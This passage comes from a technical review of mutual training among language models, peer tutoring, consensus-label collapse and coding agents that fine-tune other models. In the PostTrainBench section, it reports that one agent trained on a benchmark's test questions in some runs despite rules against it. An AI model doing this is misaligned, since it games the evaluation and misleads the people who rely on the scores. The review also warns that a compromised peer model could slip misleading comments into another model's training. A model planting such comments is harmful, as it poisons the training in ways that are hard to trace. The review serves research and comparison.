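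The gate probably does not explain all of these differences. The chemistry-stronger model tutors the physics-stronger student and passes the gate easily on the reported scores. That student should therefore have received comments on both fields from the same tutor under every rule except silence, at least in the first round. In the second round, the rules could affect the student only indirectly, through what its tutor had learned by then. This seems unlikely to decide whether the student's physics score rose or fell, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of the result.

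### Keeping comments on the question

Comments can also be useless because they are off topic. One tutor, given a simple instruction to review an answer to a question about a damped oscillator, discussed the density and ionisation energy of materials. Feedback anchoring tries to prevent this with a two-part prompt. The tutor first has to copy one technical term of up to three words exactly from the question. It must then write three to five sentences that refer to specific steps in the student's answer, without giving the correct option. A program discards the comment if the term has no meaningful word in common with the question.

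About 73% of comments passed this check in the first round and 75% in the last. Only about 2.5% named a term that wasn't in the question, and most of the other failures had a missing, empty or overly general term. Byeon and colleagues give no comparable count for the simple prompt, so it isn't clear how many irrelevant comments the anchoring prevented. The check also can't detect physics errors in a comment that names the right term.

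Another filter removes answers given in comments, such as a boxed letter or the phrase "the correct option is B", so that the copy can't just read them off. It leaves numbers in place, so a comment could still reveal a numerical result. This matters mainly when all eight attempts have failed, since otherwise the copy sees a complete correct answer anyway.

### What the training achieved

Byeon and colleagues compared OPCoD with SDPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both train each model alone on the same questions. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that, like the critic training described earlier, compares scores within a group of answers. The table's scores are average accuracies over 16 answers per question, and each cell lists the two fields in the order of the pair's name.

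| Pair | Student | Start | GRPO | SDPO | OPCoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials–physics | materials-stronger | 65.1, 48.1 | 67.8, 53.8 | 62.2, 52.3 | 70.5, 55.3 |
| Materials–physics | physics-stronger | 56.0, 51.6 | 66.0, 53.9 | 58.8, 51.9 | 66.1, 54.3 |
| Chemistry–materials | chemistry-stronger | 56.3, 56.1 | 62.0, 65.6 | 70.9, 65.8 | 71.3, 69.8 |
| Chemistry–materials | materials-stronger | 37.6, 65.1 | 57.3, 65.2 | 55.4, 60.0 | 57.5, 66.4 |
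| Physics–chemistry | physics-stronger | 51.6, 37.3 | 52.6, 55.4 | 51.1, 56.7 | 54.1, 58.9 |
| Physics–chemistry | chemistry-stronger | 48.6, 56.3 | 54.3, 62.8 | 56.4, 69.9 | 58.8, 70.2 |

OPCoD improved both models in both fields in all three pairs and had the highest score in every comparison. With SDPO, a model got worse in its own stronger field in three of the six cases (negative transfer). The largest drop was 5.1 points, in materials science.

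But GRPO, which uses no peer, also improved every model in both fields, so such improvement alone is not evidence for tutoring. The case for OPCoD depends on how far it beats the better of the two solo methods. Its lead averages 1.4 points across the 12 scores, but is 0.4 points or less on five of them. The largest lead is 4.0 points, on the materials science score of the student that was stronger in chemistry.

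### How much the tutoring added

Leads of this size could arise by chance. Byeon and colleagues give one score for each trained student and no measure of variation between training runs. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same benchmark four times with each solo method. The standard deviation of scores in the field the model was trained on was 4.3 points for SDPO and 5.2 for GRPO in physics, 3.3 and 1.6 in materials science, and 0.6 and 1.1 in chemistry. Their runs were longer and covered one field at a time, so the variation in OPCoD may differ, but a lead of one or two points in physics from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

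The gate gives another rough check on whether the comments helped. On the reported scores, the two chemistry-stronger students start without comments because their tutors fail the gate. The tutors' gaps are still 0.24 at the end. If the gate also stayed closed in the second round, these students received no peer feedback, and their leads over SDPO of 0.4, 4.0, 2.4 and 0.3 points (1.8 on average) must have come from something else. The other four students led SDPO by 2.1 to 8.3 points, or 4.3 on average. We would expect this pattern if the comments helped, but it also suggests that a lead of several points can appear without them. The check is only suggestive, because the gaps may have dropped below 0.2 halfway through.

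The gains in physics are also harder to interpret because the first round of fine-tuning seems to have harmed the model's physics, so some of the later improvement may just be recovery. Hübotter et al. and Adhinarta et al. both report a physics score of 59.2 for Qwen3-8B before any extra training. The physics specialist in OPCoD started at 51.6, and no student finished above 58.8. The groups divided the data in the same way but may not have tested on identical questions. In chemistry and materials science, the best OPCoD students did finish well above the original model's scores of about 41 and 59.

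Solo training that started from the original model reached higher scores. Zhang and colleagues' I-SDPO scored 75.3 in physics, 81.2 in chemistry and 74.5 in materials science, while OPCoD's best scores were 58.8, 71.3 and 70.5. The comparison isn't equal, because I-SDPO used twice as many answers per question and could show reference solutions to the copy. A fairer test would train the original Qwen3-8B on both fields with OPCoD's budget, but nobody seems to have reported one.

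It is also unclear whether the content of the comments matters. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this for a related self-distillation method in mathematics. With the correct solution in the copy's prompt, Qwen3-8B's average on three competitions rose from 63.1% to 65.0%. It rose to 65.3% with no solution and to 65.1% with the solution to a different problem. In these tests the trained model reasoned at length before answering, and its scores were nearly as high when the copy's reasoning mode was off. When the trained model had to answer without long reasoning, it improved substantially only if the copy's reasoning mode was on, and the correct solution again gave no advantage. OPCoD turns this mode off throughout, so these results may not apply to it. But Byeon and colleagues compared peer comments only with no comments. They didn't test comments about other questions or the student's comments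 on its own work, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the peer's knowledge.

The evidence that written criticism helps is stronger for one-way training. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) had an expert model review a student agent's actions, then write a critique and a better action. Students trained to produce the critiques beat students trained only on the corrected actions in every setting tested. Unlike in OPCoD, the student learns to write the explanation itself.

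OPCoD may also weaken skills that its tests don't measure. Byeon and colleagues tested each student only in the two fields it had trained on. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained a model with SDPO on a single science field, its average score in other areas fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. After SDPO training in physics, the score for using software tools fell from 57.9 to 12.5, though this varied a lot between runs. In programming, SDPO made the model much better at the problems it had trained on but 2.5 points worse at new ones, while GRPO made it 3.7 points better at new ones. Peer comments might reduce such losses, but until someone tests other skills, a developer should assume they can occur. The method may not suit every starting model either. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), which shares two authors with the OPCoD paper, SDPO training reduced the mathematics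 score of Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without post-training, to zero within 20 steps.

All the students in OPCoD share one base model, which limits the knowledge they can exchange and may let hidden traits pass between them, as a later section explains. OPCoD also needs an answer key to write the initial training solutions, find a correct attempt for the copy, and score the models for the gate. The next section covers groups of models that train without one. Byeon and colleagues warn that a compromised peer could slip misleading comments into another model's training. The resulting error would be harder to trace because the comment no longer appears in the student's prompt once the student has learned from it.

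### Other ways for two models to train each other

No independent replication of OPCoD seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In most other recent work on two-way training, models exchange something other than written comments. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) may be the most similar to OPCoD. It proposes critics that develop together with the models they criticise, for writing that has no checkable answer.

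The simplest thing for models to exchange is a correct answer. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), a model trains on a peer's successful answers when all its own attempts at a question fail. These are also the questions on which OPCoD's comments should matter most, but here the student sees a full solution and doesn't need to interpret advice. Most of the benefit remained when the peer's answers came from an earlier solo run, with an average gain of 1.8 points. A developer could therefore reuse old answers instead of training the two models together.

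In other methods, the models exchange probabilities, as the image classifiers did in deep mutual learning. *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model, each of which also learned to match the other's probabilities. When both copies trained on the tasks in the same proportions, they scored 22.50 and 22.45, slightly below the 22.83 of ordinary fine-tuning. When the proportions differed, they scored 24.07 and 23.92, and both beat ordinary fine-tuning on either mixture. Copies of one model can evidently teach each other something if their training has given them different strengths.

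The peers can also come from different developers. In *DrugReason* (2026), a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs, a Llama model and a Qwen model learn from each other's probabilities for each possible label. This works despite their different vocabularies because they compare only the labels. Each model still trains mainly on the kind of evidence assigned to it, which helps preserve their differences. *Corroborative Learning* (2026) tested another kind of mutual training on 36 pairs of models and linked the gains to how well the two models complemented each other. Written comments would also work between unrelated models, since any language model can read them, but Byeon and colleagues have so far tried them only between related ones.

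## Training a group of models on its own answers

OPCoD relies on an answer key at several points, but many questions don't have one. A group of models can still train on these questions if something else supplies the label, the answer that training treats as correct. Usually this is the group's own combined answer, such as the result of a vote. A developer can also divide the models into roles, so that each learns a different part of the task from the same discussion. Some methods give the models a shared reward, but something outside the group still has to compute it.

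Models can learn from their combined answer because it is often more accurate than their individual answers. In an earlier example, three models that each got 70% of questions right, with independent errors, produced a vote that was right 78.4% of the time. If training taught each model to reproduce the vote, each would score 78.4% alone. But they would then give identical answers, so the next vote would also score 78.4% and they would have nothing more to learn from it. If they could reach 78.4% while keeping their errors independent, which is the difficult part, the next vote would score 88.0%.

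### Generators and critics

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) designed a method to address this difficulty. They copied one model six times to make three generators and three critics. Each generator answers a question. The critics then read a summary of the other models' answers and write revised ones, and the most common revised answer becomes the label.

Each model then trains on its own part of this debate. A generator trains only on those of its own first answers that match the label. A critic trains on whole sequences, from the first answer to the revision, that end at the label. These come from two sets, one in which the first answer was different and one in which it already matched:

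critic's data = w × corrected sequences + (1 − w) × unchanged sequences

The developer chooses w, the share of the data that comes from corrections. The corrected sequences should raise the fix rate, and the unchanged ones should keep the break rate low (the first section defines both rates).

Suppose the generators answer 12, 12 and 15, and all three critics then answer 12. The first two generators each gain a training example from their own working, while the third gains none from this question. The third critic gains an example of changing 15 to 12, and the other two gain examples of keeping 12. After 500 questions, Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned all six models and used the new versions in the next round of debates.

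The table gives accuracy on easier problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, after one round of training. In the last three columns, three agents debate and then vote. "Joint training" means fine-tuning one model on all the answers that matched the label, then using copies of it in the debate.

| Model | One untrained model | Debate, no training | Debate, joint training | Debate, separate training |
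|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

Separate training raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over an untrained debate with the same number of agents and rounds, and by 2 to 5 points over joint training. Most of these scores have standard errors of about two points, so no single lead over joint training is very certain, but separate training was ahead in all 12 comparisons across MATH, arithmetic and simpler word problems.

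The difference grew with further rounds. Over five rounds of separate training, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0%, and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. With joint training, accuracy levelled off after the first round and then fell. Subramaniam and colleagues reported no results beyond five rounds, so the gains may have stopped soon afterwards.

These scores describe the whole group, which still debates when it answers the test questions, so they don't show what one model would have learned if its peers were removed. The closest evidence comes from the jointly trained model, which scored only 0.6 to 4.6 points higher on MATH than the untrained model when both answered alone. Running the separately trained group is also expensive, because the developer has to store and use six sets of weights. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) describes a translation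 method that avoids this expense. Several models combine their translations to produce shared training data, each model trains on those data separately, and the developer keeps only the best one.

### Why separate training keeps the answers different

In multiagent finetuning, each generator learns from its own successful solutions, so a small initial preference for one method or subject can grow. If every model trained on the same winning answers, they would all move towards one way of solving problems.

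Subramaniam and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model of three topics, where S_A, S_B and S_C are a language model's accuracy on each. A round of training multiplies each accuracy S by 1 + S/(S_A + S_B + S_C), because the model trains on more examples from topics it already answers well. The three values are then scaled to add up to 1, which represents the model's limited capacity. A model that starts at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 reaches 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after one round, and 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 after five. Another model that happens to start slightly better at topic B will specialise in B.

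This explains why the models become different, but not why the group becomes more accurate. Suppose three models each start with an accuracy of one third on every topic and then specialise in different topics, so that their accuracies on any one topic are 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right rises from 70% to 73%. The chance that at least two are right falls from 26% to 24%, so a majority vote would do slightly worse. The real system must gain from something else, perhaps from critics that learn to recognise a specialist's good answer. The mathematical model also assumes that training uses only correct answers, whereas the real method uses answers that match the vote.

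The measurements support the claim that the models stay different. Subramaniam and colleagues measured how often the agents' final answers disagreed and how similar their solutions were. Diversity dropped sharply over successive rounds of joint training, but with separate training it stayed level or rose, depending on the measure, and accuracy tended to rise with it. Asking for variety was less effective. When they gave each copy of Llama 3 a different identity in its prompt without training it, the group scored 50.8% on MATH, about the same as in an ordinary debate. Making the jointly trained model's answers more random was also less effective than separate training.

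### Shared rewards and examples from a peer

CORY, an earlier method introduced in *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trains two copies of a model, called the pioneer and the observer. The pioneer answers a question alone. The observer reads the question and the pioneer's answer, then writes its own. Each model receives the sum of the rewards for both answers, so each benefits when the other improves.

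The models periodically swap roles during training. Otherwise, the observer could come to rely on having an answer to read and do badly without one. After training, either model can work alone.

The sum can reward a model for a wrong answer. If the pioneer earns 0 and the observer earns 1, both receive 1. This is useful when the pioneer's partly correct attempt helped the observer, as Ma and colleagues found it can. But the pioneer receives the same credit if the observer ignored its attempt.

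Ma and colleagues tested CORY on Llama 2 with school-level word problems and compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained a single copy of the model. Both methods penalised moving the model's probabilities too far from their original values. Across a range of penalties, CORY offered a better trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. It still needs outside scoring, however. A fixed rule scored the word problems, and in a second test, on film reviews, a separate classifier scored how positive each text was.

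*MACPO* (2024) applies mutual learning to alignment, the training of a model to behave as people want. Weak teachers and strong students each learn from good responses written by the other. They also learn to avoid bad responses of their own, which the developer obtains by fine-tuning copies of them on examples of bad behaviour. The premise is that a model learns more from good responses it wouldn't have written itself and from bad ones it would be likely to write. Although the models exchange only positive examples, a student may still copy a mistake in a weak teacher's response.

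### Rewarding answers that predict a peer's answer

More recent methods often use the group's answer as a reward or as a weight in training. One approach borrows peer prediction from mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies how to create useful incentives. Someone who can't verify a report may still learn something from how well it predicts another person's report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen use this idea in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* to evaluate and train language models when reliable supervision isn't available.

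Peer-Predictive Self-Training (PST), a method published in April 2026, uses a related score but needs no labels. Several models answer a question in turn. The last combines what came before into a final answer, which serves as the reference. For each earlier answer, PST compares the probability of the reference with and without that answer in the prompt:

r = log p(reference | question, own answer) − log p(reference | question)

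weight = 1 / (1 + exp(r/3))

If r = 3, the model's answer makes the reference about 20 times as probable, and the weight is 0.27. If r = −3, the answer makes the reference about a twentieth as probable, and the weight is 0.73. An answer that doesn't change the reference's probability has a weight of 0.5. The weights are meant to produce small changes in a model that already agrees with the group and larger ones in a model that doesn't.

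Three small models were trained together in the PST experiments: Gemma 2 with two billion weights, Llama 3.2 with one billion and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion. Their average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the benchmark. Individual models gained 0.9 to 7.7 points. The table compares these averages with those for models fine-tuned on answers matching a majority vote.

| Questions | Before training | Fine-tuned on vote | PST |
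|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 15.58% | 15.64% | 18.58% |
| MATH, numerical answers | 25.98% | 26.20% | 28.13% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 64.45% | 65.63% | 68.78% |

PST did better than training on the vote in every case, but the models were tested on questions they had seen during PST training. The models may therefore have settled on better answers to those questions without becoming better at new ones. The developers acknowledge that larger datasets would let them test on unseen questions. They also compared PST with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the models in those comparisons trained on other questions, which gave PST an advantage.

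They also report that the best model after PST, Qwen, beats a vote among the three original models. Qwen had already beaten that vote on all three benchmarks before PST. Sampling several answers can also improve accuracy more than PST did. Gemma's accuracy on the MATH questions rose from 20.9% to 23.9% after PST, while combining four answers from the model before PST gave about 38%. PST improves a single answer without adding computation when the model is used, but a developer who can generate four answers per question gains much more from a vote.

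### A puzzle in PST's weights

The weights seem to push training in the wrong direction. PST trains every model except the last on the answer it wrote, so a larger weight makes that answer more likely. Yet an answer with r = −3, which points away from the group's answer, receives almost three times the weight of one with r = 3.

Suppose a model gives A half the time and B half the time, and the group's reference answer is A. If both answers had the same weight, the pushes towards A and B would cancel out on average. With weights of 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, the model would learn to give B more often and so move away from the group's answer, which could help only if that answer was wrong.

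The implementation notes in the appendix confirm that these models train on their own answers but don't explain the choice of weights. Elsewhere the developers describe PST as amplifying informative reasoning and suppressing uninformative reasoning, which would require the opposite weighting.

PST could still work for other reasons. The order of the models changes between passes through the data, so each model may sometimes come last and train on the combined answer in the normal way, which would pull it towards the group. Sampling could also help if the developers make it less random than the model's own probabilities, because training on the samples then strengthens answers that were already likely, whatever the weights. A direct test would reverse or shuffle the weights and leave everything else unchanged. If the gains remained, they would have little to do with peer prediction.

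The developers also give a mathematical argument that no model gets worse. Let s_i be the accuracy of model i and v the strength of the group's combined judgement. They assume that

ds_i/dt = α(1 − s_i) × max(v − s_i, 0)

dv/dt = β(1 − v) × max_i s_i

where α and β are positive constants. Each model improves while the group's judgement is better than its own, and the group's judgement improves as the best model does. But v can never fall under these equations. If even one model starts with an accuracy above zero, v rises towards 1 and every model eventually becomes perfect. The equations assume that agreement improves the group's judgement, so they can't show what happens when the models agree on a mistake.

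### When the group agrees on a mistake

In the earlier example, three generators answered 12, 12 and 15. If the correct answer is 15, the critics still agree on 12, which becomes the label. The first two generators then train on their wrong solutions, and the third receives no reward for its correct one. The third critic trains on the change from 15 to 12 as an example of a successful correction, even though it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

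The mistake can then grow stronger in later rounds. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and the three models give the wrong one with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. A vote on independent answers will be wrong 57% of the time. If the vote is wrong and training moves every model a fifth of the way towards the label, the probabilities become 0.76, 0.76 and 0.36, and the next vote will be wrong 71% of the time. A second wrong label raises this to 80%. If the first vote had been right, the same amount of training would have reduced the chance of a wrong second vote to 39%.

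*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in a model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. A popular wrong answer earns a reward, becomes more common, and is more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

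The loop can reduce accuracy quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps. The model's reward kept rising because its answers increasingly agreed with one another. In another study, the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Simple fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small model for reading product images became less accurate when it repeatedly trained on the consensus of seven of its own answers, perhaps because those answers were too similar.

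Much of this evidence comes from taking a vote among a single model's samples. Different models should share fewer errors than those samples do, but the difference may be small when the models all start from the same base model, as in multiagent finetuning.

### Why wrong labels sometimes do little harm

Early in training, a wrong label may have little effect because few answers match it. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which only 37% of the majority's labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model gives 64 answers to a hard question, all of them wrong, and the most common one, which becomes the label, appears only five times. The other 59 answers (92%) still correctly receive a reward of zero. Later in training, 60 of the 64 answers may match the wrong label, and then at most 6% of the rewards are correct.

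The effect on other questions depends on whether the errors share a pattern. Using five models, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that majority-vote labels changed the weights in almost the same direction as correct labels. Reversing 30% of the correct labels at random also left the direction intact, because unrelated errors cancelled out over many questions. Reversing the same share according to one rule destroyed it, because those errors all pushed the weights the same way.

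A group may therefore still improve overall if its mistakes are unrelated, such as one slip in a probability question and another in a geometry question, but a group that forgets to convert units in every physics problem will strengthen that habit. Measuring how often models fail on the same questions, as in the section on choosing models, doesn't distinguish these cases, because two models can miss the same questions for reasons that vary from question to question. A developer should also check whether the shared errors follow a pattern.

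Even unrelated errors do harm. The models may keep repeating their wrong answers to the training questions, and in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, training with correct labels still led to better results on new questions than training on the group's own answers.

The number of training questions also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training without labels was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong on 512 or more. According to the paper, the model settles on an answer to each problem while also developing tendencies that affect all the problems together. With more problems, each one receives a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, but the common tendencies grow just as fast. In the experiments, removing the part of the change common to all the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse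 return. Small datasets aren't better in general, since they also give the models less to learn from.

### Outside checks and stopping early

Diverse models help, but even they can't detect an error that all of them make. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* concludes that techniques for stabilising training without outside information delay collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong consensus.

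A check from outside the group can overturn the majority answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives verified answers more weight in the vote. If two models answer 12 without verification and a tool supports the third model's 15, counting the verified answer three times makes 15 the label. In work covered by *Checking the Checkers*, only 25% to 39% of the answers one verifier approved were correct, but giving them more weight still beat training on a simple majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected did harm, probably because it also removed many correct ones.

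Another option is to pay people to label some of the problems. In one study, labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose them deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A small labelling budget may therefore be best spent on problems where the consensus seems likely to be wrong.

Most groups also stop improving after a few rounds. With PST, Qwen's accuracy on the MATH questions peaked at 35.2% on the third pass through the data and fell to 33.8% by the fifth. Llama's accuracy on the arithmetic word problems peaked at 60.1% on the fourth pass, then fell to 58.7%. These drops are small enough to be partly due to chance, and some of the other scores were still rising on the fifth pass. PST's developers expect further training on the same questions to help little, because the models have already learned most of what they can from the group's judgement.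 *Checking the Checkers* reports that with larger training sets, every reward based only on a model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

The reward can keep rising as accuracy falls, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. The developer can better judge this by testing each model after every round, alone and as part of the group, on a small set of questions with known answers that were kept out of training. When accuracy starts to fall, the developer can return to the last good version.

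## Letting an AI agent fine-tune another model

In the methods described so far, a developer chose the training questions, wrote the code and decided when to stop. A coding agent can act as the tutor and take over all of this work. The agent receives a student model, a goal and a machine with a GPU, the kind of chip used to train language models. It then finds or writes training data, writes and runs the training code, tests the new weights, revises its approach and submits a trained model.

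### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The student was the base version, which can continue text but has had no post-training. The agent's goal was a high score on HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model completes Python functions from short descriptions. The agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU, internet access and no starter code.

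The agent first tested the student on 20 problems, and the student solved none. The agent then searched the web for public programming exercises and wrote code to fine-tune the student on them with LoRA. Because the rules prohibited training on the test, it wrote a filter to remove exercises that contained the names of HumanEval functions. The filter listed a little over 70 names, about half the number of problems in the agent's later tests, so some test problems may have ended up in the training data.

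The first training run used 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, and then it timed out. The agent had about four hours left, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the next run finished. The test program then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. The student now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

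The agent recovered from each failure without help, but it lost more than half its time to a training run that could not have finished within the limit. Timing the first few minutes of the run would have shown this.

### What ten hours of training achieved

Rank and colleagues tested agents on four base models and seven benchmarks. The agent trained a separate model for each of the 28 combinations. The overall score is a weighted average, in which a benchmark counts for more if the developers' own post-training gained little on it:

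weight ∝ 1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

A point in competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point in function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for a piece of software. The table shows the overall score and the scores on five of the benchmarks, averaged over the four models.

| Models | Overall | Function calling | Word problems | Programming | Science | Competition maths |
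|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Base, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% | 31.5% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 5.0% |
| Official post-trained versions | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 29.2% |

Overall, the best agent's trained models outscored untrained models given a few worked examples in their prompts, but only because of function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse. Base models often lose points by answering in the wrong format. On the four-option science questions, they scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. Worked examples show the right format without any training, so much of what the agents taught may also have been format. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach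 about 30% fairly easily this way, and think matching the official models will need harder methods.

Agents beat official models on a few narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89% in function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. Another small model, SmolLM3, reached 91%, against 84% for its official version. The official models also have to handle conversation, reasoning, many languages and safety, while the agent's model only had to do well on one test. The 89% may also be unreliable, because the same agent trained on this benchmark's test questions in other runs.

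Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Newer agents did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before the best agent's result, scored 9.9%.

### Better tools and fixed plans

An experienced engineer would avoid some of the agents' mistakes by habit. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned such habits into fixed procedures for preparing data, training, testing and planning. The agent has to check that its examples match the format of the real test, make a short trial run before a full one, and inspect 15 random answers after each test. It then logs the data, settings, result and next step.

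With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The gain for GPT-5.4 is uncertain because Rank and colleagues measured its score without the procedures, in the same agent software, as 20.2%. The two baselines therefore differ by 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.7 points the procedures added. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training procedure, the score on one base model fell from 32.6% to 20.2%, below the 26.7% the agent reached with no procedures. Either the procedures depend heavily on one another or scores vary a lot between runs.

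An agent that executes well can still fail if its plan is wrong. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and separated strategy (the training method, the source of data and the order of stages) from execution (settings, formats and bug fixes). They conclude that agents execute reliably, since the trained models beat the base models on every benchmark. However, they found that training had started in only 900 of the runs, so their conclusion applies mainly to the agents that reached that stage.

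The agents rarely changed strategy between consecutive training jobs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. In every combination of model and benchmark, Claude Code was more likely to adjust all the weights, and Codex was more likely to train a small part, as LoRA does.

The low rate doesn't prove that the agents were wrong, since the strategy they kept to may have been the best one available. Lim and colleagues tested this by continuing a run in two ways from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights), with the same time left. The continuation in which a person told the agent to switch strategy did better on all three benchmarks they tried, by up to 17.4 points. When a person instead reviewed the plan before training, the agent sometimes began with a different strategy but then kept to it just as firmly.

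Advice from a second agent didn't change the first agent's strategy either. Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of training advice and an evaluator agent that criticised its models. With this help, it closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the official one, compared with 48.6% alone. It followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. In one case, the evaluator suggested reinforcement learning, and Claude wrote the code but never ran it.

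### Four agents that reuse one another's models

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more time and hardware. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with eight GPUs each, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to do well in six areas at once: mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, following instructions and household tasks in a text game. The agents could use public data and Qwen's own answers, but could not call or download any other model. Separate software ran their jobs, removed test questions from the data and scored the results. The agents saw their scores on one set of six tests. Zhou and colleagues kept a second set, with different questions in the same areas, and didn't tell the agents about it.

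After 104 hours, the agents' model scored 67.3 on the first set and 48.2 on the second. Qwen's official Instruct version scored 66.5 and 47.9, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The agents' model was much better at the household tasks and much worse at logic (63.0 against 79.5 on the first set). Without the household tasks, it would trail the Instruct version by 1.8 points on the first set and 1.2 on the second. It scored well below another official Qwen version, which reasons at length and scored 80.5 and 63.0.

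According to the record of the work, Agent 3 finished its first fine-tuning and then examined the answers that had hit the length limit. Of 292 such answers to logic puzzles, 238 repeated the same text in a loop. Loops appeared when the student always chose its most probable next token, as it did in five of the six tests. Reinforcement learning had not removed them because it used randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. The agent therefore had the student write a quarter of its training answers by always choosing the most probable token. Looping answers then earned a low score, and training made them less likely. With this change and a new set of training problems, the student's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other agents copied the method within hours.

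The agents also reused one another's weights. For the first 15.8 hours they only read their teammates' files. The person running the experiment then told them that the result would count for the whole team, and within a minute one of them had copied a teammate's model. They did this 57 times in all. Often they merged two models by averaging their weights, which can work when both started from the same base. From hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents. One agent's training alone reached 61.7, merging raised this to 65.5, and training the merged model on its own shortest correct answers brought it to 66.1. (These scores come from tests with a shorter answer limit than the final ones.)

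It isn't clear how much the teamwork added. Zhou and colleagues ran only one team and didn't compare it with four agents working separately or with one agent using all 32 GPUs. The four agents also had similar ideas. Within an hour, all of them had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training sets. They later tried two alternatives and dropped each after one round. They often checked the format and length of their data but rarely whether the answers were correct. One agent planned a filter for doubtful answers but never ran it. A stronger model, which the agents were not allowed to call, had written the main collection, so the student could still inherit that model's traits.

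### Why these budgets are not comparable

The agents had very different amounts of computing time and different tasks, so the increase from 23.2 in March to 67.3 in October may not reflect rapid progress.

| Experiment | Hardware and time per run | GPU-hours | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | one H100, 10 hours | 10 | one model for one benchmark |
| Yu and colleagues | one H20, 10 hours | 10 | one model for one benchmark |
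| Lim and colleagues, own experiments | four A800s, 10 hours | 40 | one model for one benchmark |
| Zhou and colleagues | 32 GPUs, 104 hours | 3,315 | one model for six areas |

Zhou and colleagues' agents had over 300 times as many GPU-hours as an agent in a single PostTrainBench run, although the hours aren't directly comparable because an H20 trains models much more slowly than an H100. Their agents were also newer models and began with working code. Running that code unchanged raised the student's score from 16.1 to 36.4. The tests and the method of averaging also differed.

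Gains also shrank as computing time increased. The agents' best model reached about 60 after $2,400 of GPU time and fees, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. A developer with one GPU should therefore expect something closer to the PostTrainBench results, especially if one model has to do several things well.

### Repairing misaligned behaviour

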